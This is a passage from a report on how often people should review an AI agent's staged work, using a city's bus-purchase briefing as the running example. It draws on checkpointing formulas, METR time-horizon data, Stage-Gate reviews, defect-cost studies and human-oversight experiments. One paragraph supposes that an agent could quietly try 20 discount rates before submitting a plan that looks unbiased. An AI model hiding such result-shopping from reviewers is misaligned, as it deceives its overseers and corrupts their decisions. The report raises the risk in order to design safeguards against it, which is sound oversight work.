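The model needs a clear line between correct and incorrect results, as Zhou and colleagues note, but their own tasks sometimes lacked one. In two hotel-booking trials, participants had trouble deciding whether the agent had made a mistake, for instance when it chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. A bus briefing involves many such choices. The city's records can show the service life, but not whether the briefing should value cleaner air by its effect on health or by what residents would pay for it. If the transport director sends that section back, the agent redoes it to suit the director's judgement, and the model can't be used to judge whether the time was well spent.

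The model also assumes that the person doesn't know the task well and has to read from the last approved point to find an error. But the fleet manager would go straight to the service life, just as two experienced players of a cooking game, one of the study's tasks, skipped ahead to the moments that mattered. When the person finds errors faster, the best schedule has fewer checks, even though an expert's checks are the most likely to catch something. The model leaves out that advantage because it treats everyone's checks as perfect.

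The model probably exaggerates rework as well, because it counts everything after a wrong step as spoiled. In the briefing, correcting the service life leaves much of the other work as it was. People also don't always send work back. In two of the study's document-processing trials, they downloaded the file and fixed the errors themselves.

The model's most important gap is its assumption that the person catches every error. In that first study, participants missed errors in five of the 40 trials, two involving hotel bookings and three involving the cooking game. In the cooking game, they saw that something had gone wrong but couldn't identify where it began. They had expected the agent to correct its early mistake later.

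A missed error does more damage in a staged process than the four-stage calculation suggests. Once someone approves a step, the model treats it and everything before it as correct, and any later search for an error starts from that point. A reviewer who finds the draft's conclusion odd could check every sentence against the approved cost table and never reach the assumption list, where the 12 years came from. If a result still looks wrong after such a search, somebody should reopen the earlier approvals.

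Fallible reviewers also undermine the model's goal of reaching a correct result in the least time. If the final check can miss errors, some briefings will reach the council with errors, and the quickest schedule may be the one with the least review. The city would have to decide how many staff hours it would spend to avoid one wrong recommendation. For a purchase of this size, that number could easily exceed the total hours spent on diagnosis and rework.

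### How far apart to put the checkpoints

Engineers who run supercomputers have a similar problem. A long calculation may fail partway, so they save copies of its state, called checkpoints, at intervals and restart from the latest one. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating a lot of work after each failure.

The reviewer's version of the problem needs four quantities. Let W be the amount of work between reviews, C the cost of one review and M the average amount of work between serious errors. Let r be the cost of redoing a piece of work relative to doing it the first time. Reviewing costs C once every W, so C/W for each unit of work. An error comes along once every M. If nobody can see it until the next review, and the agent then redoes the whole interval, it costs r × W. The total overhead per unit of work is:

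C/W + r × W/M

A longer interval shrinks the first part and increases the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at:

W = √(C × M / r)

With r = 1, this is the formula that *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) gives for silent errors, which corrupt a calculation without stopping it. In the survey, C is the time needed to verify the result and save it. Saving a document takes almost no time, so for a briefing C is nearly all review. Young's formula, √(2 × C × M), is better known and applies to crashes. A crash is obvious at once and on average comes halfway through an interval, so on average it wastes only half the interval's work. An agent's wrong assumption behaves like a silent error because the work continues despite it.

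Both formulas are approximations. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues note in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) that Young's formula is valid only when saving and recovery take far less time than the average gap between errors. The same limit applies to review. If the agent makes a serious error in every stage, the formula doesn't help, and the city should use a different agent or write the briefing itself.

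In the four-stage briefing, a 10% error rate means roughly one error every ten stages. If a review costs a tenth as much as a stage and redoing work costs as much as doing it the first time, the best interval between reviews is √(0.1 × 10), or one stage. If the agent improves to one error every 40 stages, the interval doubles to two stages. It also doubles if the error rate stays at 10% but redoing work costs only a quarter as much as doing it the first time. With both improvements, the interval is four stages, so the only review comes at the end.

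Rework may take less time if the agent is faster, or if dependency records like the Rosens' limit what it has to rebuild. The supercomputing survey describes a special case where the effect is stronger. If a machine can rerun failed work at twice the original speed, the best interval between checkpoints grows with the two-thirds power of the time between failures instead of the square root. Stopping a quick, cheap run of a commercial research agent early would save hardly any rework. It would be worthwhile only if people catch more errors in a plan than in a report, or if they have information the agent needs.

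The survey also covers adding quick checks between slower ones. Two extra verifications in each interval are worthwhile if one verification takes no more than a third as long as saving a copy. The same idea applies to a briefing, although the exact threshold doesn't, because saving a copy takes almost no time. The city could have software compare every service life in the draft with the assumption list, and reserve the transport director's time for the points where the agent has to choose a direction.

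Most real checks are imperfect, both in computing and in offices. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues report that checks which miss some errors or raise false alarms can still be useful, though the best places for them are no longer evenly spaced. They suggest favouring the checks that are most accurate for the time they take. More frequent reviews can make up for a weak reviewer if each review has the same independent chance d of catching an error. The error then survives 1/d reviews on average, and the best interval shrinks to √(C × M × d / r). At a 20% catch rate, the reviewer should look more than twice as often as a perfect one. But one person's reviews aren't independent. A fleet manager who read "12 years" and thought it normal will probably think so next time too, so more reviews by the same person would mostly take up time. A different reviewer, or a more specific question, would help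 more.

Finally, the agent needs a sound earlier version to return to. Aupy and colleagues modelled a machine with 100,000 components that fails about every nine hours, takes ten minutes to save a copy and keeps only the last three. The best interval between saves was around 100 minutes, and the risk of having no good copy left when an error came to light was 1 in 2,617. When they made saving ten times faster, the best interval fell below 35 minutes. Errors still took as long to surface, so the risk that all three copies were corrupt by then rose to one in two. The city should keep every approved version, because documents take up little space and, if someone questions the service life in the final week, the last sound version may be the first one.

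### Whether the error rate stays the same

The spacing rule treats M as fixed, so an error is as likely in the tenth hour of work as in the first. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that agents behave roughly like this. He used data from METR, a research organisation that tests agents on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a person would need. If a task consists of many small steps and failing any one of them fails the whole task, then each extra minute of task length carries the same risk, and the agent's success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. Each agent has a half-life, the length of task it completes half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

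If the failure rate is constant, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times as long as those it completes 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, METR's figures were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant error rate much worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, then the longest it had recorded. A constant error rate would give an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. The 50% horizon is uncertain because the test had few long tasks, but it would have to fall to about 84 minutes to match the measured 80% horizon. Both measurements come from METR's original set of 170 tasks, 14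 of which take at least eight hours. METR (2026) has since enlarged the set to 228 tasks, including 31 of that length, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with newer ones.

Because of this gap, a manager who heard only the five-hour figure would make the stages far too long. With a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, the agent should have a 90% chance of completing a task that takes a human 44 minutes. METR fits a different kind of curve to its results, and drawing one through the two measured points puts the 90% mark at about seven minutes.

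One explanation is that the agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because the early steps are the hardest or because it recovers from some mistakes. Ord adopted this view in February 2026 (Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Another explanation, which Ord had raised in a footnote to his original paper, is that some tasks are harder per minute than others. Suppose the agent has a half-life of 29 minutes on four tasks in ten and 18 hours on the other six. Its risk of failure is constant within each task, but its average success rate across all tasks is 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes, as METR measured. The agent tends to fail the hard tasks early, so its longer successes are almost all on the easy ones.

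Zhao proves that the curve alone can't distinguish these explanations. Whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, the standard curve is consistent with risk that falls, stays level or rises within each task. For Opus 4.5, the ratio is about a tenth. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish the explanations. If the risk is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a comparable two-hour task. If the risk falls as the work goes on, the two one-hour successes are less likely than the single two-hour success.

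Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of falling risk in any of the main analyses. For the five leading models in the original data, the runs pointed to rising risk, as expected if errors compound. But the result depends on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the data, including that a long task behaves like a short one that simply continues. In the newer data, it also depends on how the human completion times were obtained. When Zhao used only tasks METR had timed with people, none of the ten leading models clearly showed rising risk.

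A reviewer can act sensibly without settling this. They don't know at the start whether the task is easy or hard, but the first review helps them find out. In the two-group example, four tasks in ten are hard. If the first hour of work passes a careful review, the chance that the task is hard drops to about 14%. The next interval can then be longer, which is also what the supercomputing survey recommends for machines whose failure rate declines. After a serious error in the first hour, the reviewer should come back sooner, even if the agent has repaired it. This supports putting the first checkpoint early, but an agent that was good at collecting prices shouldn't be trusted for that reason with a new kind of work, such as writing the recommendation.

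METR's figures can't supply M for the bus briefing. Ord points out that every task in the set he used could be scored automatically, and that none required agents to deal with other agents or tight resource limits. No automatic scorer would catch the 12 years, so an agent could do well on METR's tasks and still get the briefing wrong.

The city could estimate M from its own reviews by counting how many stages pass between serious errors, but it can count only the errors reviewers catch. If they catch one every 20 stages and miss half of all serious errors, the true rate is one every ten, and the spacing rule makes the interval about 40% too long. As reviewers become less careful, they report fewer errors, so the agent appears to improve and the formula makes the interval even longer.

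## What gated projects and editorial workflows show

The city has no review records yet, so it can't estimate how often its agent goes wrong. For decades, other organisations have paused work to review it, and researchers have studied the results. Most of this evidence concerns new products, software and scientific papers, and some of it is weaker than its reputation suggests.

### Cooper's stages and gates

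The best-known scheme is Stage-Gate, which Robert Cooper of McMaster University developed for taking a new product from idea to launch. *The Stage-Gate Idea to Launch System* divides the work into stages, typically five, with a gate before each. Each stage prescribes the team's tasks. Each gate is both a quality check and an investment decision, because the managers who act as gatekeepers control the resources for the next stage.

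Before a gate meeting, the team summarises what it learned in the stage just finished. According to Stage-Gate's own website, the gatekeepers judge every project by the same six criteria: strategic fit, advantage over competing products, market attractiveness, technical feasibility, fit with what the company already does well, and financial reward against risk. They then choose one of four outcomes. "Go" releases the resources for the next stage, "kill" ends the project, "hold" suspends it, and "recycle" sends it back for more work.

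The transport director's review of the bus cost table could end in any of these ways. The director might recycle the table if its maintenance figures came from the wrong type of bus, or kill the briefing if the state had just banned new diesel buses and left nothing to compare. People are most likely to forget the "hold" option, which applies when, for example, the finance office hasn't yet chosen a discount rate. Without it, the director would have to approve a table that may be wrong or send back work that has nothing wrong with it.

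Fixed criteria help only if two gatekeepers would apply them the same way. *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (Boehm, 1983) contrasts "real-time response", which can't be tested, with a testable requirement that the system answer a particular type of query within two seconds. For the bus briefing, "well sourced" is too vague. The director could instead require every figure that could reverse the ranking to come from the city's own records or carry a note explaining why it doesn't.

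### Whether gates improve the work

Cooper's *The Stage-Gate ® Product Innovation System* cites studies in which about 75% of American product developers used some form of the scheme. Many managers presumably find it useful, but companies also copy one another, so its popularity is weak evidence that it produces better products.

The main evidence in its favour comes from surveys. *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch* reports on 211 businesses and looks for practices that set the top performers apart. It also acknowledges that there is little hard evidence about which form of governance works best, or whether it has any effect. A survey like this can't show whether careful reviews improve performance, because a profitable company can afford them and may have them as a result of its success. The survey also leaves out companies that ran careful reviews and went bankrupt.

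A field study, *Accelerating product developments via phase-gate processes*, concludes that gates help companies work faster and use resources better if they install and manage the gates properly. It says this requires redesigning how managers make decisions, control projects and reward people. The condition is sensible, but it makes the claim hard to disprove, because anyone can blame a failure on poor installation.

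The most serious criticism is that gates discourage learning. Sethi and Iqbal (2008), in *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, argue that rigorous review criteria can restrict what a team learns during a project and so hurt the performance of novel products. Suppose, for example, that the approved outline for the bus briefing compares buying diesel buses with buying electric ones. While collecting prices, the agent finds a manufacturer that leases electric buses and replaces the batteries itself. A reviewer who checks only whether the findings match the outline will treat leasing as a digression, even though it may be the city's best option.

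How much this matters depends on how much people know at the start. *The Practice of Project Management in Product Development* deals with projects that face "unknown unknowns", where much of the plan has to emerge by trial and error. *Between flexibility and discipline in new product development* (2018) describes four product teams, two successful and two not. One of the successful teams radically redefined its product halfway through, which the study attributes to flexibility combined with expertise. Four cases can't show how often such a change succeeds, and people tend to see flexibility as wise after a success. But they suggest that the person who approves a change of direction should know the subject.

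The criticism applies more to some reviews of an agent's work than to others. A strict test of the buses' service life can't suppress anything useful, because service life is a matter of fact, but a strict test of scope could. At a review of findings, the director could ask what the agent found that doesn't fit the outline. The agent could then mention leasing in its answer, without having to choose between hiding it and breaking an approved plan.

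### Projects that nobody stops

Managers seem to use the "kill" decision less often than intended. *Idea to Launch Stage Gate Model* (2015), a practitioner guide, lists "projects that are never killed" among the common symptoms of poor governance. Psychologists call the underlying habit escalation of commitment. People keep paying for a failing course of action partly because stopping would mean admitting that the earlier spending was a mistake.

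An agent's work costs so little that the money already spent shouldn't influence anyone, but concern for reputation still might. If the transport director approved the table that ranked diesel first and then told two council members to expect that result, the director would prefer a draft that agrees with the table because a correction would be embarrassing. Each approval gives the reviewer something to defend, and a staged process produces more approvals than end-only review.

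Before the work begins, when nobody has a position to protect, the city can reduce this problem by writing down the conditions for stopping. One condition might be that the briefing will present both options without a recommendation if the ranking changes under any discount rate the finance office considers reasonable. The city could also ask someone who didn't approve the cost table to review the draft.

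### Looser gates

In response to complaints of rigidity, Cooper has revised the scheme and describes versions that scale with the size of the project. They use "spiral development", in which a team makes an early version, then repeatedly gets reactions to it and revises it. Teams may also carry out some activities simultaneously. These changes borrow from agile software development, where teams work in short cycles and expect the requirements to change. The gates remain, but people have already tried the product before it reaches them.

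*Modified stage-gate(r) regimes in new product development* offers some evidence that firms make such changes to improve efficiency without significantly sacrificing novelty. It surveyed 72 engineering managers in the car industry, 48.6% of whom said their companies used the traditional stage-gate process. With so few managers, though, the statistical test could easily have missed a moderate loss of novelty.

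Cooper and Zhao (2026) go further in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, arguing that AI has shortened development cycles so much that companies should care less about perfecting each investment decision and more about how fast they learn. This is an argument rather than a trial result, but it suits an agent that can rebuild a cost table in minutes. Before asking for approval, the agent could run the table with high and low values for each assumption to find the few assumptions that belong in its checkpoint packet.

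### How much more a late correction costs

The usual justification for early review is that errors cost far more to fix later. The classic evidence is a curve in Boehm's paper, based on data from IBM, GTE, Bell Labs and the contractor TRW. On that curve, the cost of fixing an error climbs steeply from the requirements phase to the finished system in use. Boehm argues that this is because a late correction means reworking and retesting a lot of design, code, documentation and training material.

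Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is often 100 times more expensive than fixing it during requirements and design. The figure of 100 is better known than their qualifications, which were that the ratio is closer to 5 for small, noncritical systems, and that a good architecture can lower it even for large ones by confining most fixes to small modules. *An Ounce of Prevention* (2001) repeated a range of 50 to 200, and *Measuring the Fitness-for-Purpose of Requirements* (2024) still presents the rise in cost as an established fact.

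In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for the source of this belief. Nearly every citation they followed led back to Boehm's 1981 textbook or related work, and the data points behind Boehm's curve had never been published. A later report by Stecklein and colleagues listed nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's book used real project data, and four of the others were fictitious examples. Some companies had reported high ratios, including 137 to 1 and 117 to 1 on large projects, but outsiders could not check them. NASA's Johnson Space Flight Center reported that certain minor defects took only slightly longer to fix late in a project (1.5 hours) than early (1.2 hours).

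Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers recorded when they worked on each task, which phase had introduced each defect and which phase removed it. To estimate the cost of a fix, the researchers took all the time spent on a review or test and divided it by the number of defects it removed, so the estimate includes the time spent looking. For mistakes in the requirements, the results were:

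| Where the team removed the mistake | Median minutes per mistake | Minutes at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit test (one component) | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test (components together) | 33 | 95 |
| System test (the whole product) | 24 | 126 |

The times vary so widely within each row that the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the rows. Only one of the combinations they examined stood out. Mistakes from the planning phase took a median of 24 minutes to remove in unit testing, compared with 8 in a requirements review. The researchers concluded that there was no evidence for the effect as people usually state it. That conclusion is compatible with a twofold or threefold rise, which the last two rows suggest, but it is hard to reconcile with a hundredfold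 one.

The data cover only work before delivery, while the famous ratio concerns errors found afterwards. Menzies and colleagues reply that Boehm's charts show a 40-fold to 100-fold rise before delivery, and they found no comparable rise. They also didn't separate serious defects from trivial ones. Their typical project had six or seven people and lasted about two months, so the results may have little bearing on a large defence system.

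For anyone deciding whether to stage an agent's work, the most important detail is how these teams worked. All of them used the Team Software Process, in which developers check their own work against a list and then have colleagues inspect it, phase by phase. They removed 44% of defects before coding began. The study therefore shows that late fixes were cheap for teams that already reviewed early, and says nothing about what they would have cost without those reviews. Menzies and colleagues suspect that modern methods may have made late fixes cheaper, although they argue that this particular process mostly records work and doesn't much change it. (Two of them worked for the institute that promotes it.)

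In a separate analysis, *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, Jones (2021) found that fix time rose gently with the number of phases between a mistake and its discovery. He plotted 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project and fitted a curve in which fix time grows with the square root of that number. On that curve, a mistake that survives for four phases takes about twice as long to fix as one that survives for one. Fix time means the time spent finding the fault, repairing it and retesting (*The CESAW dataset*, 2021).

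Jones also objects that the slogan about early fixes leaves out the cost of finding mistakes early. People may be unwilling to read a requirements document but willing to try the software. A transport director may likewise be unwilling to read an outline closely but willing to read a draft. If so, the director will catch few mistakes at the outline stage, even if they would have been easy to fix then.

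*Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) compares Boehm's figures with those of Menzies and colleagues. It suggests that costs rise most once an error is part of a system's architecture, a contract or data already in use, though it describes this as a judgement, not a measured result. The suggestion fits both sets of evidence reasonably well. An error becomes expensive once other people have acted on it, and its age matters little before then.

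Early review can still be worthwhile when late fixes are only moderately expensive. Boehm cites a fairly well-controlled IBM study by Michael Fagan in which inspecting designs and code saved 23% of programmers' time during coding, after counting the time spent inspecting, and reduced errors in operation by 38%. This supports checkpoints better than the 100-to-1 ratio does, because it compares total effort with and without reviews.

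### When the agent does the rework

The old ratio reflects work that people had to redo by hand. If the fleet manager corrects the service life after the draft is finished, the agent can recalculate the table and rewrite the affected pages during a lunch break. By the spacing rule, reviews can be further apart when rework takes less effort. Early review is then worthwhile mainly for catching errors that people would miss in the finished draft.

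Suppose one assumption list in ten contains a serious error. The transport director catches 70% of these errors when reading the list, which takes five minutes, and 50% when reading the draft, which takes an hour. The agent's time costs nothing, but the director has to read the draft again after a correction. Over 100 briefings:

| | Draft review only | List review, then draft review |
|---|---|---|
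| Time spent reading lists | 0 | 500 minutes |
| Drafts the director has to read twice | 5 | 1.5 |
| Time spent on second readings | 300 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Briefings that reach the council with the error | 5 | 1.5 |

Reading the lists takes 500 minutes and saves 210, so as a way of avoiding rework it loses time. But it also keeps 3.5 wrong briefings from the council, at a cost of about 83 minutes of the director's time for each. For a decision about a fleet of buses, that is a bargain. (The sums assume that an error the director missed in the list is no harder to spot in the draft.)

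Because the agent can redo work quickly, it could also start by writing a rough version of the whole briefing for the fleet manager to read and discard. Seeing the ranking might prompt the question about service life sooner than any list would. Boehm reports an experiment across several projects that compared writing full specifications with building prototypes, and a mix of the two worked better than either alone. The risk is that somebody forwards the rough briefing instead of discarding it.

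However fast the agent is, recalculating can't undo a mistake once the council has voted, the city has asked manufacturers for bids, or a contractor has started digging up the depot. The strictest gate therefore belongs just before the work leaves the agent's workspace and other people start to rely on it. An assumption list that only the agent will use can have a much lighter check.

### Why editors start with structure

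Editors have their own version of staging. A book or long report usually goes through several passes, and although publishers name and divide them differently, the order is broadly the same. An editor first settles what the document should cover and how its parts fit together, then works on the argument, and leaves individual sentences and facts until later. Each pass exposes different faults:

| Pass | What the editor asks | A fault it could expose in the bus briefing | A fault it could miss |
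|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and structure | Does the document answer the question, in a sensible order? | Charging costs are spread over three chapters, so nobody can add them up | The charging costs are wrong |
| Argument | Does each conclusion follow from the evidence? | The briefing claims quieter buses will attract passengers but shows only that they are quieter | The noise measurements come from a different model |
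| Sentences | Will readers understand what the writer means? | "The buses need replacing" could mean the whole fleet or only the oldest | A perfectly clear sentence is false |
| Facts | Is the claim true, and does the source support it? | A maintenance figure comes from a report on trolleybuses | The council never asked about maintenance |

The order saves work because earlier passes may cut text that later ones would otherwise have to edit or check. If an editor spends ten minutes a page on the sentences of a 20-page draft and then decides to cut five pages, 50 minutes of that work is wasted. Any text that replaces those pages needs editing too. A fact-checker also loses time by tracing sources for a paragraph that is later cut.

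It also helps with attention, since a reader who is correcting commas is unlikely to notice a missing chapter. Software reviews offer some evidence that it helps to look for one kind of fault at a time. Boehm and Basili report that reviews in which each reader takes an assigned perspective catch about 35% more defects than undirected ones (range 15% to 50%). Part of the benefit may come from wider coverage, since the technique combines what several readers find. The city could use this technique by having the fleet manager check the briefing against how buses actually run, the finance office check the costs, and a council assistant check whether the briefing answers the question.

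A director should review the structure of an agent's draft before improving the wording, though it is tempting to do the reverse. Clumsy passages in a person's writing often show where the writer hasn't finished thinking. An agent can write fluently about something it has misunderstood, so its sentences look ready for a final polish even when the structure isn't. Wording is also the part of the job that the agent needs least help with.

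The editorial order has a serious drawback for the bus briefing because the editors would not catch the 12-year service life until the last pass, after they had arranged and polished an argument for diesel. Checking facts late makes sense when the author knows the subject and few errors would change the conclusion, but it is risky with an agent that may have taken the most important number from the wrong page.

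The city should therefore check any figure that could reverse the recommendation before it reviews the argument. The other facts can wait for the draft. There won't be many such figures. Boehm and Basili estimate that about 80% of avoidable rework in software comes from 20% of the defects, and a briefing may well be similar. If a late check does change one of the important figures, somebody needs to read the argument again, even if it was already approved.

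The formulas in the cost table also deserve an early check. Boehm and Basili cite a study of 27 spreadsheets in which 44% contained serious errors, mostly in the formulas, even though the developers were experienced and had been confident that their spreadsheets were right.

How the material reaches reviewers also matters. Boehm criticizes reviews that give people a huge stack of paper at 9 a.m. and expect them to find and resolve every problem by 5:30 p.m. He recommends sending the material a week to a month ahead and holding meetings to explain parts of it. A 20-page briefing doesn't need a month, but the advice to break it up still applies. He also describes a program that compared the inputs and outputs of the modules in a large system and found more than 50 significant inconsistencies for less than $30 of computer time. Checks like this don't need a fixed place in the sequence, because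 software can repeat them after every pass.

### Reviewing a study before its results exist

The best-measured case of early review in publishing is the Registered Report. Reviewers for scientific journals normally see a study after it is over, but with a Registered Report they review the question and the method before the researchers have any results. If the plan is good, the journal accepts the paper in principle, whatever the results. The reviewers return at the end to check that the researchers followed the plan and drew reasonable conclusions.

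*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

A figure of 96% is implausibly high unless psychologists almost always predict correctly. Scheel and colleagues think Registered Reports plausibly reduce two distortions. Journals prefer positive results, so studies without them often go unpublished. Researchers who need a positive result can also try different analyses until one produces it. Accepting a paper before its results are known removes much of the reason for both.

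The comparison has a selection problem, because researchers chose which format to use. They may prefer a Registered Report for a risky hypothesis, since the journal will publish it even if the hypothesis fails. Many Registered Reports also repeat earlier studies that people already doubted. Either tendency would lower the share of positive results even if early review had no effect. These tendencies would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap of 52 percentage points, but nobody can tell from these numbers how much of it they explain.

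Fewer positive results don't necessarily mean better research either, since a badly designed experiment can also find nothing. In *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports*, Soderberg and colleagues (2021) had 353 researchers judge the quality of papers from a set of 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparable ordinary papers. On average, the Registered Reports scored higher on all 19 criteria. On a scale from −4 to +4, the gap was about one point for the rigour of the methods, but too small to distinguish from zero for novelty and creativity.

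That last result bears on Sethi and Iqbal's worry about gates, because strict early review here was associated with better methods and no clear loss of originality. But researchers had again chosen the format themselves, and careful researchers may be more willing to submit their plans to criticism. The ratings also exclude plans that failed the early review and studies that researchers abandoned. Raters who approve of Registered Reports might score them generously if they recognise them. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, set out to compare Registered Reports with closely matched ordinary ones, but matching can't account for unrecorded differences such as an author's private reasons for choosing a format.

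The transport director can use the same idea. The discount rate determines which kind of bus ranks higher, and a director who wants electric buses and has seen both results will find plausible reasons to ignore discounting. The finance office should choose the rate before it sees the table, and write down why.

This is harder to enforce with an agent than with a laboratory. An experiment may take months, so reviewers can be fairly sure that the results don't exist yet. An agent can calculate the table at 20 discount rates before it proposes one, and the plan it sends for review will look the same as if it hadn't. As in Gao and Xiao's trading study, one such choice can decide the result. The city could hold back the price data until it has approved the method, or it could have the agent report the result for every rate in an agreed range. The second option is easier and doesn't depend on anyone's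 restraint.

### Keeping to an approved plan

Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the final document will follow it. Many researchers preregister their studies by filing a public plan before they begin, often without journal review. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared the hypotheses in 459 such plans with those in the published articles. It found that 52% of the articles left out at least one planned hypothesis, 57% added one, and 18% changed the direction of a prediction.

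Some of these changes were probably improvements. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) point out in *Comparing dream to reality* that keeping to the plan isn't always feasible or even desirable. Undisclosed changes are a problem because readers will assume the plan was followed unless they look it up.

The agent in the bus briefing may have good reasons to depart from its outline, such as the leasing offer. It should attach a short list of departures to the draft, with a reason for each. The agent won't list a section it drops by accident, so a separate program or agent should also compare the draft with the approved outline and assumptions. Without that comparison, even a carefully reviewed outline gives the city little protection. With both the list and the comparison, the director can judge the changes without rereading everything.

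### What carries over to agents

Cooper's gates let a company, which has more ideas than money, move engineers and funds from a weak product to a better one. An agent's checkpoints mostly don't free up resources this way. Stopping the bus briefing saves only a few dollars of computing, and the city is short of reviewers' time. If six departments each have an agent's work waiting for the same finance officer, somebody has to decide which work deserves an hour of attention and which can go ahead with a lighter check. Comparing projects by common criteria, as stage-gate does, could help with that decision, but the criteria would be the harm an error could do and how hard it would be to reverse, instead of profit and market share.

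Editing can also improve an author's later reports, a benefit the city may not get from correcting an agent. An author who learns from one edit that a legal minimum isn't a working life will probably remember it when writing the next report. An agent may start its next briefing without the correction unless someone stores it with a note of what it covers. Without that record, the fleet manager will make the same correction each time, and the reviews won't get shorter.

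An editor will often repair the poor structure of a manuscript that took a year to write, even when a new structure would be better, because redrafting would take too long. An agent can redraft quickly, so the director can throw the draft away. The city could even ask for two briefings, one organised by type of bus and the other by route, and choose the one that makes the decision clearer. This adds an hour of reading but little other work, and a weak structure is easier to notice next to a better one. Both drafts should use the same approved assumption list. Otherwise, they may assume different service lives for the buses, and the director may end up choosing between those assumptions without knowing it.

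## Experiments with people reviewing an agent's work in stages

People may review an agent's plan or draft differently from a colleague's, so the city would learn more from experiments with agents than from product gates or journals. The four experiments here used short tasks with known answers, such as filling a shopping cart or finding the best-rated products in a dataset. Researchers could therefore check whether a reviewer was right, but such tasks lack much of what makes the bus briefing difficult.

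### When checkpoints save time

To test their scheduling model, Zhou and colleagues recruited 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent. Each person did three kinds of task: an eight-step online shopping trip, a 12-step image edit and 16 moves in a cooking game. They did each kind twice with different content, once checking only at the end and once at the model's scheduled checkpoints. The researchers planted an error at the same place both times. These errors were based on mistakes real agents had made, such as failing to replace an item that was out of stock. Participants had to find the error before the agent could redo the work.

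Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. The reduction was 17% on shopping, 16% on the game and 7% on image editing, but the location of the error mattered much more than the task. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, they increased the time by 4.5%, because people had already stopped to approve correct work.

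The 12-year service life is an early error, so this result favours checking it early. When every step carries the same risk, a run's first error also tends to come early, because it can fall at step eight only if the previous seven steps were right. The researchers assumed each shopping step had an 87.5% chance of being right. At that rate, 63% of the runs that go wrong do so in the first four steps.

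In ordinary use, the saving would probably be smaller than 13.54%, because every pair of runs in the comparison contained an error. Each participant also had one run without an error, so that they wouldn't expect one every time. At the success rates the researchers assigned to the model, about a third of runs would have no error, and extra checks on those runs can only add time. If the checks add 4.5% to the time, as they did when errors came late, the average saving falls to roughly 7% or 8%.

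Nearly all the time saved came from the agent running for less time. In an average run, participants spent 32 seconds confirming results and 22 seconds looking for the error, and waited another three and a quarter minutes for the agent. Checkpoints shortened the search for the error by 17%, or about four seconds, and the agent's running time by 22%, or about 48 seconds. (The paper calls the second figure a cut in redo time, but the totals add up only if that means all of the running time.) Since the total fell by 36 seconds, participants must have spent about 16 seconds longer confirming results, even though each confirmation was quicker.

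People therefore spent about 12 seconds more reviewing per run. This was worthwhile for a participant watching a loading screen, but the transport director would be doing other work while the agent ran and might notice only the extra reviewing.

Nobody in the trial checked every step, but the researchers simulated that option. They placed checkpoints at random, varied how many there were, and ran each version 5,000 times. Total time rose when there were very few or very many checkpoints. With the best number of checkpoints, random placement took only slightly longer than the model's schedule. So a city that can't estimate the reliability of each step may lose little time by placing checkpoints by rule of thumb, as long as the number is about right. This probably holds only when the steps are alike, as they were here. The steps in the bus briefing are not alike, because one wrong service life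 can reverse the recommendation, while a wrong date in the fleet's history doesn't affect it.

### Editing a sound plan can make it worse

In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants judged steps the agent had already carried out. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) also tested whether people could improve a plan before the agent acted on it. The researchers recruited 347 people online, divided them into four groups and kept 248 for the analysis. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could correct its actions as it carried out the plan, a third could do both, and the last could do neither.

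The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and did six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. Participants could add, delete, rewrite or split the steps of a plan. During execution, they could approve each proposed action, comment on it or choose a different one. The researchers graded every plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the plan covered all the requirements in enough detail to carry out. They had picked three tasks for which the agent's own plan was perfect and three for which it was flawed.

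| Task | Grade of the agent's plan | Average grade after people edited it | Calibrated trust in the plan | Correct results with nobody involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0.11–0.27 | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.11–0.21 | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 0.03–0.10 | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 0.80–0.97 | 95% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 0.82–0.90 | 98% |
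| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 0.75–0.85 | 6% |

(The ranges cover the different groups. The next part explains calibrated trust.)

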